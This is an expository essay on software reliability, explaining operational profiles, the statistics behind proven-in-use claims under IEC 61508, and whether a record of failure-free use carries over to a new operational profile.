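# Operational profiles and whether past use of software represents its future use

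## Why a record of safe use is evidence only for similar use

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input reaches a piece of software in a given use. Reliability engineers need one because software fails from design mistakes rather than wear, and a mistake causes a failure only in the circumstances that expose it. A program's reliability therefore depends on who uses it and for what.

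This matters most when somebody wants to use existing software for a new purpose. A manufacturer whose temperature controller has run for years in chemical plants without a failure may want to sell it to a power station, and will cite that record as evidence that the software is fit for the new use. Engineers call this a proven-in-use claim. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, allows such claims under certain conditions. Makers of driverless cars and AI systems can argue similarly from miles driven or tasks completed. The statistical reasoning is basically sound, but the record is evidence about future use only if that use resembles past use.

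### Deterministic programs, uncertain failures

Attaching a probability of failure to a program may seem odd, because a program that runs twice on exactly the same input, from exactly the same starting state, does the same thing both times. If it fails the first time, it will fail on every such run until someone repairs it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that in this sense software reliability is meaningless, since a program either meets its specification or does not. For this reason, engineers often call software failures "systematic" and hardware breakdowns "random".

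Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers those labels very misleading. The word "systematic" describes the way a fault turns into a failure. What a user wants to know is when the next failure will come, and that remains uncertain however deterministic the code. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, trace the uncertainty to two sources: nobody knows which of the possible inputs would make the program fail, and nobody knows which inputs will arrive. (A developer who did know the first would simply fix the fault.)

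A demand, or input case, is everything that affects one run of the software: its inputs, their order and timing, and the state it starts from. The definition has to be this wide because otherwise the same demand could produce different results. It can include things that the developers never thought of as inputs. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a case in which a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

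A fault's failure region is the set of demands on which that fault makes the software fail. The fault's size is the probability that a demand falls inside this region. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the software fails on a demand drawn at random from a stated operational profile. Both probabilities depend on the profile as well as the code.

Fault sizes vary enormously. Littlewood reproduces figures that the IBM researcher E. N. Adams published in 1984 from problem reports on large IBM systems. About a third of the faults were so small that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. But these sizes depend on how IBM's customers used the systems, and the same tiny fault may be large for a customer who uses the system differently.

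Suppose a billing program has a single fault, which makes it fail on one refund in ten. Shop A handles one refund in every 10,000 transactions, and Shop B handles one in every 100. The pfd is then 10⁻⁵ for Shop A and 10⁻³ for Shop B, although both run the same code. Over 10,000 transactions, Shop A has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If Shop B buys the program because Shop A saw none, it should expect about ten failures in its first 10,000 transactions.

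Something like this happened in public in 1994, when users learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. The Los Angeles Times, in *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?*, explained that the chip looked up part of each answer in a table of about 1,500 numbers, and that five entries were missing. Although this was a flaw in hardware, it was a design fault, and it behaved just as a software fault does: the same pairs of numbers triggered it every time. Intel treated every possible pair as equally likely, which gave one error in 9 billion divisions. It assumed that an average spreadsheet user makes 1,000 divisions a day, and concluded that such a user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. (Nine million days is in fact nearer 25,000 years.)

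IBM (1994) instead simulated the kinds of calculation that people actually do, and found errors far more often. The Los Angeles Times reported that IBM estimated the error would occur once in 100 million divisions, and that a typical financial user could meet it every 24 days. Intel's estimate of the waiting time was about 375,000 times as long. Only a factor of 90, the difference in pfd, comes from the mix of numbers. The rest comes from the amount of use, since IBM's figures imply about four million divisions a day and Intel assumed a thousand.

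### What a failure-free record supports

Suppose that a program has met N demands and has not failed on any of them. Call its pfd q. If the demands are independent of one another and each has the same chance q of causing a failure, the probability of N successes in a row is (1 − q)^N. To turn this into an upper limit on q, choose a small number α and solve

(1 − q)^N = α.

Any pfd larger than the solution, q, would have produced N demands without failure with probability less than α. The engineer can therefore state, with confidence 1 − α, that the pfd is no greater than q, which is called the confidence bound. Taking logarithms gives N = ln α / ln(1 − q), which is about ln(1/α)/q for small q. Since ln 20 is about 3.0 and ln 100 is about 4.6, a claim at 95% confidence requires about 3/q demands without failure, and a claim at 99% requires about 4.6/q. For q = 10⁻³, the exact numbers are 2,995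 and 4,603.

Some software runs continuously and has no separate demands to count. Its reliability is expressed as a failure rate λ per hour. The chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives t = ln(1/α)/λ.

| Claim | Failure-free record for 95% confidence | Failure-free record for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd at most 10⁻² | 299 demands | 459 demands |
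| pfd at most 10⁻³ | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| pfd at most 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 demands | 46,050 demands |
| at most 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours |
| at most 10⁻⁶ failures per hour | 3 million hours | 4.6 million hours |
| at most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 30 million hours | 46 million hours |
| at most 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |

Some published versions of these numbers contain errors, so anyone who looks them up should check them against the formula. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Its table of required histories, as reprinted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), gives 3 × 10⁶ hours at 95% confidence for continuous functions at SIL 1 but only 4.6 × 10⁵ hours at 99%. Higher confidence requires more evidence,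 so the second figure should be 4.6 × 10⁶. The table also uses the strict end of each level's range, so its correct entries are ten times what the level's minimum requirement would need. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives the right hours for the minimum requirement but labels them as 90% and 95% confidence, where the formula gives 95% and 99%. A reader pointed out the 90% error within weeks, and Ladkin accepted the correction in a mailing-list message, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013).

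Strictly, 95% confidence is not a 95% probability that the claim is true. Calculating that probability requires starting with a belief about the pfd held before seeing the record, then updating it by Bayes' rule. The choice of method hardly matters here. If every value of the pfd from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that it lies below q after N clean demands is 1 − (1 − q)^(N+1), which shifts the numbers in the table by one demand.

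A related calculation shows how weakly a clean record supports predictions of future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives a further t hours is then t₀/(t + t₀), so it has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving another t₀ hours and a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another 10t₀ hours.

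Even when every condition holds, a record of safe use cannot in practice demonstrate very high reliability, because the amount of use required grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. Butler and Finelli calculated that a single system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight would need more than a million years of testing before its first expected failure. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that the 10⁻⁹-per-hour requirement for airliners could not be demonstrated this way.

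### The argument, premise by premise

The formula gives a limit on the pfd in the use that produced the record. To apply that limit to a new use, the supplier needs several further assumptions. Ladkin lists three conditions, and Ladkin and Littlewood list more. Together, these conditions give roughly the following argument.

Premise 1: The product in the new use is the same as the product in the record.

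Premise 2: Somebody detected and recorded every failure in the earlier use.

Premise 3: The record is long enough for the claim.

Premise 4: The runs in the record were independent of one another, and each had the same chance of failure.

Premise 5: Future demands will follow the same operational profile as past ones.

Conclusion: The confidence bound from the record holds in the new use.

The requirement that the product be the same rules out even repairs. A repair may remove one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood points out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the program. The conservative course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count its hours of use from zero. A supplier who issues a new version every year may therefore never accumulate enough hours on any one version.

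Detecting failures requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output was correct. If the oracle catches only a fraction c of failures, the equation becomes (1 − cq)^N = α, so an oracle that misses half of them doubles the number of demands needed. In field use, the oracle is often the customer. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, observe that people who use office software often cannot tell a genuine failure from their own misunderstanding, and frequently blame themselves. A usage history based on customer complaints will therefore show fewer failures than occurred.

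Length of record is the easiest premise to check, since it only takes arithmetic, but total hours don't show how long each copy ran. A million copies running for one hour each and one copy running for a million hours both count as a million hours. Daniels and Tudor object that the million short runs give no assurance that any copy would get through a second hour.

They object most strongly to the assumption of independence, and they conclude that assuming a constant chance of failure is unwarranted for most software. One of their examples is a program that adds one on every run to a counter that can hold nothing higher than 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and then fails when the counter goes back to zero. Just before that failure, the formula would have supported a pfd below about 1 in 14,000 at 99% confidence. Another of their programs mishandles 29 February. If it had been started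 on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

These examples are fair, and for some software they are decisive. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves restrict the method to programs that carry nothing over from one run to the next, or behave as if they don't. Many reactor protection systems qualify, since they return to a fixed initial state after each demand. Operating systems generally don't qualify; the Linux kernel, for instance, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, so some data from the previous run remains in the next.

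But the examples also show how much independence and similarity of use overlap. If a demand includes the program's starting state and the date on which it runs, then a run with a full counter or a run on 29 February is a demand that the record does not contain. The clean record was good evidence about the demands in it, but the failure came from a demand outside it. The problem therefore lies at least as much with the assumption that future demands will be like past ones as with the assumption of independence.

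The discussion below concerns the last premise, that future demands will follow the old profile. An assessor can test the other premises, at least in principle, by checking logs, version numbers and code. The last premise is about events that have not happened yet, often at a site the supplier does not control. It also assumes that somebody has worked out the old profile, which is a substantial task.

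Engineers in other fields can get around this problem, for example by building a structure to bear more than it will ever carry and then trusting it under any ordinary load. This reasoning depends on continuity, meaning that a slightly different load has a slightly different effect. Software lacks this continuity, because of two demands that differ in a single digit, one may fall inside a failure region and the other outside it. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini hold that failure-free operation in one context usually cannot support a claim about another, even a similar one. In their 1993 paper, they add that nobody knows how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on a program, so there is no scale for judging whether the new use is milder than the old.

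Test records can have the same problem. Engineers intensively tested the software of the main reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, as part of the case for its safety. According to Littlewood, those tests were not statistically representative of the demands of real operation, so nobody could calculate a pfd directly from them. The experts relied on judgement instead, and agreed that the evidence as a whole did not support the original target of 10⁻⁴ but did support 10⁻³. A review of the plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ was sufficient.

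Ladkin gives an invented example of a supplier who relies on a record of the wrong kind of use. The supplier has 100 temperature sensors in the field, with somewhat over half a million hours of operation between them and no dangerous failures. That is enough for SIL 1 even at 99% confidence. The sensors normally sit in air at around 100°C. Occasionally a fault raises the temperature to as much as 500°C, and the operators shut the plant down, which restarts the sensor software. A new customer's plant reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. These temperatures are within the sensor's specification, and the assessor judges the two uses similar enough. The product also differs slightly, because some chips have been replaced, though the software is the same. In the heat, some of the new chips send out error signals, sometimes four at once, and without shutdowns to restart it, the software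 runs out of room to log them. The sensor now fails about once a fortnight, which is some 300 times the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

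## What an operational profile is and how one is made

We can judge whether future use will follow the old operational profile only if we know what the old profile was. The usual method of working out a profile comes from John Musa, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. *The operational profile in software reliability engineering* (Musa, 1992) gives an overview of the method, and *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) explains how to organise the work.

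Musa wanted developers to put their effort into the functions that people use most, and to test each function about as often as people use it. Showing that old software was fit for a new site was not his main aim. A fairly rough profile is enough to guide development and testing. A profile that supports a safety claim may need far more detail, and much of the argument about operational profiles is over how much detail such a claim needs.

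### From customers to operations

The 1993 method works down from customers to operations in five stages. The developer lists the kinds of customer who will buy the product, then the kinds of user each customer has, and estimates each group's share of the total use. The developer then lists the system's modes, such as normal running, overload and maintenance. Within each mode, the developer lists functions, which are tasks as the users see them, and notes any conditions that change how the program handles them, such as the amount of traffic. Finally, the developer matches each function to one or more operations, which are the tasks the finished program performs.

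Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the probability of a particular use. Suppose that a company makes telephone exchanges for offices. Hospitals account for 40% of all use, receptionists for 30% of hospital use, night-time mode for 10% of those receptionists' use, and call transfers for 20% of their use in that mode. Night-time transfers by hospital receptionists then have a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0024. The total probability of a transfer is the sum of such products over every combination of customer type, user type and mode.

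Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, teach a shorter version. The developer identifies everyone and everything that can start an operation, lists the operations, asks experts to review the list, estimates how often each operation occurs, and divides each rate by the total. As a rough guide, two operations should differ by more than 100 lines of code. Most products have between 20 and several hundred operations, and each operation takes about half an hour of staff time. Littlewood and Strigini report a higher figure from Musa's projects, about two person-months for a team of ten working for 18 months, which is only about 1% of the total effort.

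The rates may come from logs of an earlier release or from records of a similar product. Musa argues in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that they are usually not difficult to find, because a company rarely approves a new product without first estimating how much people will use it. He adds that a profile with errors is much better than none. Littlewood and Strigini are more confident in profiles for software that controls physical plant, which engineers know well, than in profiles for interactive software, whose users often find unforeseen uses for new features.

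### Fone Follower

Musa's standard example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service that he adapted from a real AT&T project, changing the name and some details. Subscribers phone the service and enter the numbers where they expect to be at various times. The service then forwards their voice calls and faxes. If nobody answers a voice call, it tries the subscriber's pager, if any, and then voicemail. Subscribers, system administrators, the telephone network and Fone Follower itself can all start operations.

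Musa and Williams give the following profile, and use it to divide 500 test cases among the operations:

| Operation | Probability | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.21 | 105 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.19 | 95 |
| Fax call | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | 0.13 | 65 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.10 | 50 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | 0.10 | 50 |
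| Enter forwarding numbers | 0.09 | 45 |
| Check part of the phone-number database | 0.009 | 5 |
| Sign up a new subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Remove a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Recovery after the hardware fails | 0.000001 | 0 |

(Other versions exist. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, puts fax calls at 0.15, for instance.)

The number of test cases for each operation is its probability multiplied by 500 and rounded. Every operation should have at least one test, so adding and deleting subscribers get one each. Recovery from hardware failure gets two because it is critical. The total is then 504.

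The tester still has to decide which faxes to send in the 85 fax tests. Musa advises dividing the possible inputs into groups that the program processes differently, such as faxes forwarded within the local calling area, and choosing among the groups with equal probability. At this level the method no longer reflects actual use. Its assumption is much the same as the one Intel made when it treated every pair of numbers as equally likely.

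The assumption can matter a good deal. Suppose that Fone Follower fails on every fax it forwards abroad, and that the tester has divided faxes into four groups, one of them for faxes going abroad. The tester would then estimate a pfd of 0.17 × 0.25, or about 0.04. If only 1% of a region's faxes go abroad, the true pfd is 0.0017. In a region where 30% do, it is 0.051, or 30 times as high, even though the two regions have the same profile at the table's level of detail.

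### Sequences and trajectories

A list of operations also leaves out their order. Suppose Ann and Ben use the same text editor, and half of each person's operations are insertions and half are deletions. After any operation, Ann switches to the other kind with probability 0.9, and Ben with probability 0.01. Their operational profiles are the same when written as lists, but 45% of Ann's steps go from an insertion to a deletion, compared with 0.5% of Ben's. A fault that appears only at such a step therefore has 90 times as many chances to make the editor fail for Ann as for Ben.

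A Markov chain can represent the difference. It is a set of states together with the probabilities of moving from each state to the others. *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems* (Poore and Trammell, 1999) describes how to model a program's use this way. The tester first identifies the states of use and the possible moves between them, then assigns a probability to each move. The same states can serve for several groups of users, each with its own probabilities. The long-run share of time that the chain spends in each state gives the list of operations and their frequencies.

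The next move in a Markov chain depends only on the present state and not on how the user got there. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a driver who has pressed the brake pedal to the floor and may be waiting at a traffic light or trying to avoid a crash. What happens next will be quite different in the two cases. The tester can split one state into two to distinguish them, but this increases the number of states. In the early 1990s, such models needed 90 states for a simple spreadsheet program and more than 2,000 for IBM's DB2 database.

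Littlewood and Strigini's definition goes further than a list or a chain. They define an operational profile as the set of probabilities of all possible demands. For example, a control program might read a temperature and a pressure on each of 100 cycles. What it does on the last cycle may depend on what it read on the first, so a complete demand is the whole series of 200 readings, which engineers call a trajectory. If each reading can take 1,000 values, there are 1,000²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰⁰, possible trajectories.

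Nobody could write down a probability for each of these. Giving the probabilities for each reading separately would not help either, because the readings depend on one another. For example, a boiler's temperature does not jump from 20°C to 900°C between cycles. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the mistake with a program that handles hospital records. If 45% of patients are men and 10% are pregnant, a tester who treats the two facts as independent will make 4.5% of the test patients pregnant men.

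Engineers therefore usually describe a process that produces realistic trajectories. They may build a simulator that follows the known physics of the plant and add random disturbances, such as wind, in the proportions they have measured. If an older control system is running, they can record its inputs and feed them to the new program. Recordings are very realistic, but there may be too few of them. A plant that has needed an emergency shutdown ten times can supply only ten real demands for testing a new shutdown system.

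### Hidden inputs

A program is affected by more than the inputs its users give it. Littlewood and Strigini mention the queue of other jobs on the same computer, which can make a program finish too late, and whatever earlier programs left in memory. A faulty memory cell can also change the result. All of these are part of the demand, but testers often cannot set them directly, so they have to load the computer realistically and let them vary. Timing also affects the program. If a simulator runs more slowly than the real plant, messages reach the program further apart, so it seldom has to choose which of several waiting messages to handle first.

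James Whittaker and Jeffrey Voas argued in 2000 that operational profiles usually left out most of the software's environment. Software exchanges far more data with device drivers and operating systems than with people, and it competes with other programs for the computer's resources. Two customers could therefore perform the same operations in the same proportions and still see different failure rates.

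This criticism is fair for a list like Fone Follower's, which contains nothing about the computer that runs the service, but it does not apply to operational profiles in general. Littlewood and Strigini's definition already includes the program's surroundings, and engineers at Bell Laboratories had taken some account of them years earlier. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, divided the profile of an AT&T office telephone exchange into a configuration profile, for how customers set up the equipment, and a usage profile, for what they did with it. Voas himself proposed extending the profile. Developers would add inputs from other hardware and software, and an independent laboratory would collect the data from volunteers' computers.

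The harder problem is deciding how much detail to include. A profile that includes every detail of a computer's hardware, settings and other programs describes only that computer, so a safety record from it could never support a claim about another computer.

### How much detail is enough

Littlewood and Strigini show how testers make this choice for a telephone switch, the equipment that connects calls. No two calls are strictly independent, because each call changes the switch's records of which lines are busy and whom to bill, and one call often leads to another. To account for all of this, testers would have to test the switch over many long periods, in every kind of place where a company might install it.

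Testers of a telephone switch simplify by assuming that the number somebody dials has little effect on whether the next call fails, that two calls far apart in time are practically independent, and that a switch in one area code behaves like a switch in another. With these assumptions, they need only a few profiles, for different loads and arrangements of equipment. Littlewood and Strigini accept these simplifications but insist that each is a factual assumption about the switch. Testers can check some by experiment and others by reading the design. For example, the assumption about area codes might fail if the switch handles two-digit codes differently from three-digit ones.

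Engineers can safely leave a detail out of an operational profile only if it makes no difference to whether the program fails. They can't be sure of that without knowing which faults the program contains, so the choice of details is always partly a guess about undiscovered faults. Knowing the design helps them guess better. For example, if they know that a controller behaves differently in a narrow temperature band that occurs 1% of the time, they can give that band its own probability and test it separately.

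They also have to decide how many profiles to make. An average over all customers is enough for a manufacturer to predict the total number of complaints, but it may not match any actual customer. In the earlier example of the billing program, the pfd was 10⁻⁵ for Shop A and 10⁻³ for Shop B. The average is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times the true figure for Shop A and half the true figure for Shop B. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an average profile is useless to a regulator who must license a specific plant.

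### Specifications, coverage and permitted conditions

A specification sets out which inputs a program must handle and how. An arcsine function, for instance, should receive only numbers from −1 to 1. The specification doesn't give the frequency of each number, and it can't prevent another program from sending a 2 by mistake. A realistic operational profile may therefore include inputs that the specification forbids.

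Test coverage measures how much of a program's code the testers have run. A piece of code counts once, whether customers use it every second or once in ten years. High coverage may help find faults in code that rarely runs, but Littlewood and Strigini say that it cannot demonstrate reliability. If testers write extra tests by hand to raise coverage, they cannot count those tests among the N failure-free demands that support a confidence bound.

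Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate. It sets the limits of permitted use but does not include how often each condition occurs. Two fleets can both stay within a domain that allows rain, even if one drives in rain on 2% of its trips and the other on 40%.

### Rare but critical operations

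A common worry about testing in proportion to use is that it neglects rare but important operations. An example that Musa and Williams use to recommend the method illustrates this worry. A program has two operations, A with 90% of the use and B with 10%, and each has ten faults. The developers have ten hours and can fix one fault an hour. If they divide the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and weighting these by use gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If they work nine hours on A and one on B, one fault remains in A and nine in B, and the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, which is much better.

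By the same arithmetic, however, they should spend all ten hours on A. That leaves 0.1 × 10 = 1, but nobody has looked at B, which would be dangerous if B were an emergency shutdown.

Musa deals with this by giving critical operations extra weight. In the Fone Follower example, the whole system is allowed to fail 100 times per million calls, but the limit for recovery from hardware failure is 0.025 per million. The ratio is 4,000, so the number of recovery tests becomes 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2. This ensures that recovery is tested, but two tests are very weak evidence that it works. By the formula (1 − q)^N = α with N = 2, two successes show with 95% confidence only that recovery fails less than 78% of the time.

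A better solution, from Littlewood and Strigini, is to give the critical operation its own profile and reliability target. If recovery may fail at most once in 100 attempts, the testers need 299 successful recoveries for 95% confidence. They can cause or simulate the breakdowns instead of waiting for them to happen. To find the pfd of the whole system, they multiply the pfd of each class of demand by that class's true probability and add the results, so the extra tests do not distort the answer.

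Extra testing can also give a more precise estimate. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that all of a program's failures come from a class making up 1% of demands, and that a tenth of those demands fail. Of 1,000 tests chosen in proportion to use, ten fall in the class, and there is a 35% chance that none of them fails. If the testers instead take 100 tests from the class, they have a 90% chance of seeing between 6 and 15 failures, close to the expected ten.

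This works only if they already suspect the right class. Littlewood and Strigini warn that many accepted beliefs about which parts of a program are risky have proved misleading, and that acting on a wrong one can do more harm than good. They exempt classes that get more tests because their failures would be more serious, but somebody must still have thought of such a class and put it on the list.

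Critical faults are not always rare. The fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch had a more than 1 in 100 chance of appearing on any mission. Littlewood and Strigini note that a modest amount of realistic testing would have been enough to give high confidence that no such fault was present.

### How errors in the profile affect the result

Every real profile is an approximation, so it is important to know how much its errors affect the estimated pfd. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, in theory, a sufficiently wrong profile could give any estimate between 0 and 1.

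Musa (1994) reported in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* that the error in the failure rate was less than a fifth of the error in the probabilities of the functions. At that ratio, a 50% error in the probabilities would change the failure rate by less than 10%.

*Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy* (Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella, 1996) compares a program's measured reliability with estimates from reliability-growth models. These models use the failures seen during testing to estimate how reliable a program has become as developers remove its faults. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella could make the comparison because they already knew the program's faults. They repeated it with several operational profiles and found that errors in the profile did not greatly reduce the models' accuracy, though the effect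 depended on how accurately the program had been tested.

In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego simulated programs with random flow graphs, put errors into their operational profiles, and estimated their reliability with four growth models. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, so the effect of a small error does not reliably predict the effect of a large one. Chen, Garg and colleagues reached the same conclusion with two models in *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*.

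These findings may not conflict, because the effect of errors in the profile depends on where the failures are. If all operations are about equally likely to fail, overestimating the share of one and underestimating that of another makes little difference. But the billing program fails only on refunds, so guessing half the true share of refunds gives half the true pfd, and Musa's ratio cannot hold for a program like this.

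There are also reasons not to rely on the reassuring results when judging a proven-in-use claim. Growth models use data from failures, but a failure-free record has no failures to show which operations are weak. A proven-in-use claim may also be for a very low pfd, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that an inaccuracy that hardly affects a claim of 10⁻³ can ruin a claim of 10⁻⁶. For example, an error of 10⁻⁵ is 1% of 10⁻³ but ten times 10⁻⁶.

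Littlewood and Strigini know of no definitive way to measure how accurate a test profile was, even after the true one becomes known. They still advise developers to record how customers actually use the product, since a large difference from the test profile would at least serve as a warning. But in Musa's 1999 scheme, which grades organisations on five levels of maturity in reliability engineering, those at levels two to four estimate their operational profiles, and only those at level five measure them in the field. A supplier can therefore have a long record of safe use but only an estimate of the operational profile that produced it.

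## Must future use be identical to past use, or only similar?

No two sites use a program in exactly the same way. Even if a supplier has measured the old operational profile carefully and the buyer has measured the new one, the two will differ somewhere, and an assessor has to decide whether the difference matters. The assessor could apply any of three standards:

- **Identity.** Every demand has the same probability in the new use as it had in the old.
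- **Closeness.** The probabilities may differ, but by so little that the assessor can calculate an acceptable limit on how much the pfd could rise.
- **Shared limits.** Both uses stay within the same specification, such as a range of temperatures. How often each demand occurs within those limits does not matter.

Safety standards tend to use vaguer words, such as "sufficiently similar", which an assessor could read in any of these ways. The confidence bound carries over unchanged only if future use is identical to past use. Shared limits are the easiest to check, since the buyer only has to compare the site's conditions with a data sheet.

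### Shared limits

Keeping use within the specification does not protect against a higher probability of failure on demand (pfd) if the failures are concentrated in one part of the permitted range. Shops A and B both sent the billing program only ordinary transactions, but its pfd was 100 times as high for Shop B as for Shop A.

Ladkin's temperature sensor failed in a similar way at a plant where all temperatures were within the sensor's specification. Its software can log only two bursts of four simultaneous error signals, so a third burst overflows the log and stops the sensor. At the old sites, restarts prevented the log from overflowing.

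All of the new plant's temperatures had also occurred at the old sites. But a demand includes the program's starting state, so a burst of errors that arrives when the log is already full is a new demand. An assessor who compares only the temperature ranges will miss this. Comparing how often each temperature occurs would not reveal the fault in the log either, but it would show that the two uses are very different.

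### The argument for identity

Ladkin and Littlewood write that the future distribution of inputs must be "Not merely similar; but identical" to the past one. Their example is a program with a maintenance mode, which lets engineers inspect its internal data. A particular combination of inputs, which the developer knows but the buyer may not, switches this mode on. The program does not do its normal job while in this mode.

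Such combinations can be very obscure. Daniels and Tudor describe one that opened a flight simulator hidden in Microsoft's Excel 97. The user had to create a new worksheet, press F5, type "L97:X97", press Enter and then Tab, and click the Chart Wizard icon while holding down Ctrl and Shift. An operational profile is very unlikely to include this sequence.

In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, the developer gives the buyer a usage history that leaves out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to normal operation. The buyer's use matches this history exactly, except that the buyer's equipment sometimes happens to send the combination that switches on maintenance mode, and each time the safety function fails. The two profiles differ in a single input, but the history poorly predicted the program's reliability.

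The general argument is that a confidence bound holds only for the profile that produced the record. To apply it to a slightly different profile, the assessor would have to know that a slight change in use changes reliability only slightly, and software lacks the continuity that would guarantee this. Ladkin (2017), in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, explains that programs have many "sharp choice points", where their behaviour changes abruptly. A controller might run one piece of code at 499°C and another at 500°C. Since nobody knows where the remaining faults are, any change in the inputs might expose one.

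Ladkin adds that the statistical criterion is no failures, rather than one or two. He firmly rejects the idea that assessors could relax the conditions a little and accept a little less confidence in return.

### How much damage a small change can do

The argument is right about discontinuity, but it does not justify the firm "no", because a small change in use can mean either that the inputs take slightly different values or that the same inputs occur with slightly different probabilities.

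Software can behave discontinuously, so even a small change in input values can make past use a poor guide to future use. Suppose that every temperature in a sensor's history was an even number of degrees, and that a new probe reports only odd numbers. Each new reading is within one degree of an old one, but the program has never processed any of the new readings and might fail on all of them. The history therefore sets no mathematical limit on the new probability of failure on demand (pfd).

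A small change in the probabilities is different. The pfd is the total probability of all the demands in the failure regions, and this total changes only slightly if the probabilities change slightly, however irregular the regions are. In the maintenance-mode example, suppose that the new input arrives with probability p and that all other demands follow the old profile. If the old pfd was q, the new one is at most

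(1 − p)q + p,

which is no more than q + p. Even if the program fails every time the new input arrives, the pfd rises by no more than p. The same reasoning works when many demands change. The assessor adds up the increases in probability for all the demands that have become more likely, and the pfd cannot rise by more than that sum, which statisticians call the total variation distance between the two profiles.

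The table shows what this means for a buyer whose supplier has a record good enough to support a pfd of 10⁻⁴.

| Probability of the new input | Limit on the pfd in the new use |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.000101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0101 |

A buyer who needs a pfd of 10⁻³ can accept the program in the first two cases. A buyer who needs 10⁻⁴ strictly can't accept it in any of them, though in the first case a record about 1% longer would be enough.

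Closeness is therefore a sound standard, but it helps only if the change is small compared with the target. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, the new input is "infrequent but not rare", which is still far too frequent for most safety functions. Closeness also gives the right answer for the temperature sensor. Suppose the old sensors spent nine hours a year in extreme heat (about 0.1% of the time) and the new one spends four hours a day in it (about 17%). The assessor can then show only that the added risk is at most about 17 percentage points. This limit is useless to a buyer who can accept only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so the assessor should reject the claim.

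The "no failures" criterion also allows a tolerance. It applies to the past record, whereas the claim about future use is that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below some number q. A pfd of 10⁻³ allows about ten failures in 10,000 demands. Even the record may contain a failure if nobody changes the program afterwards, but at 95% confidence, one failure raises the number of demands required from about 3/q to about 4.7/q.

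Littlewood seems to have had a more modest purpose than Ladkin's "no" suggests. In a mailing-list message, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) explained that their paper was meant only to make clear the assumptions behind some very simple mathematics. On that reading, future use must be identical to past use for an engineer to use the original number, but the engineer could still calculate a worse number for a use that is only similar.

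It is hard in practice to show that the change is small. By the usual formula, an engineer who wants 95% confidence that new kinds of demand make up less than 1 in 10,000 must observe about 30,000 demands at the new site without seeing a new kind. Testing the program from scratch to a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would take just as many. If the buyer already has a log of 30,000 demands from an older system, it may be better to run the new program on them, provided that an oracle can check the results.

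Closeness therefore saves work mainly when engineers can limit the change without counting demands. For example, they could install a filter that blocks the combination for maintenance mode. If the filter works, p is zero, so the gap in the history no longer matters.

### Programs that never meet the same demand twice

Identical use, by contrast, would be enough, but for many programs nobody can show that future use will be identical to past use. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who wants to run a SIL 3 safety function on a real-time operating system (one designed to respond within set times). The client has logs of about 100 million hours without failure, more than three times what the formula requires at 95% confidence.

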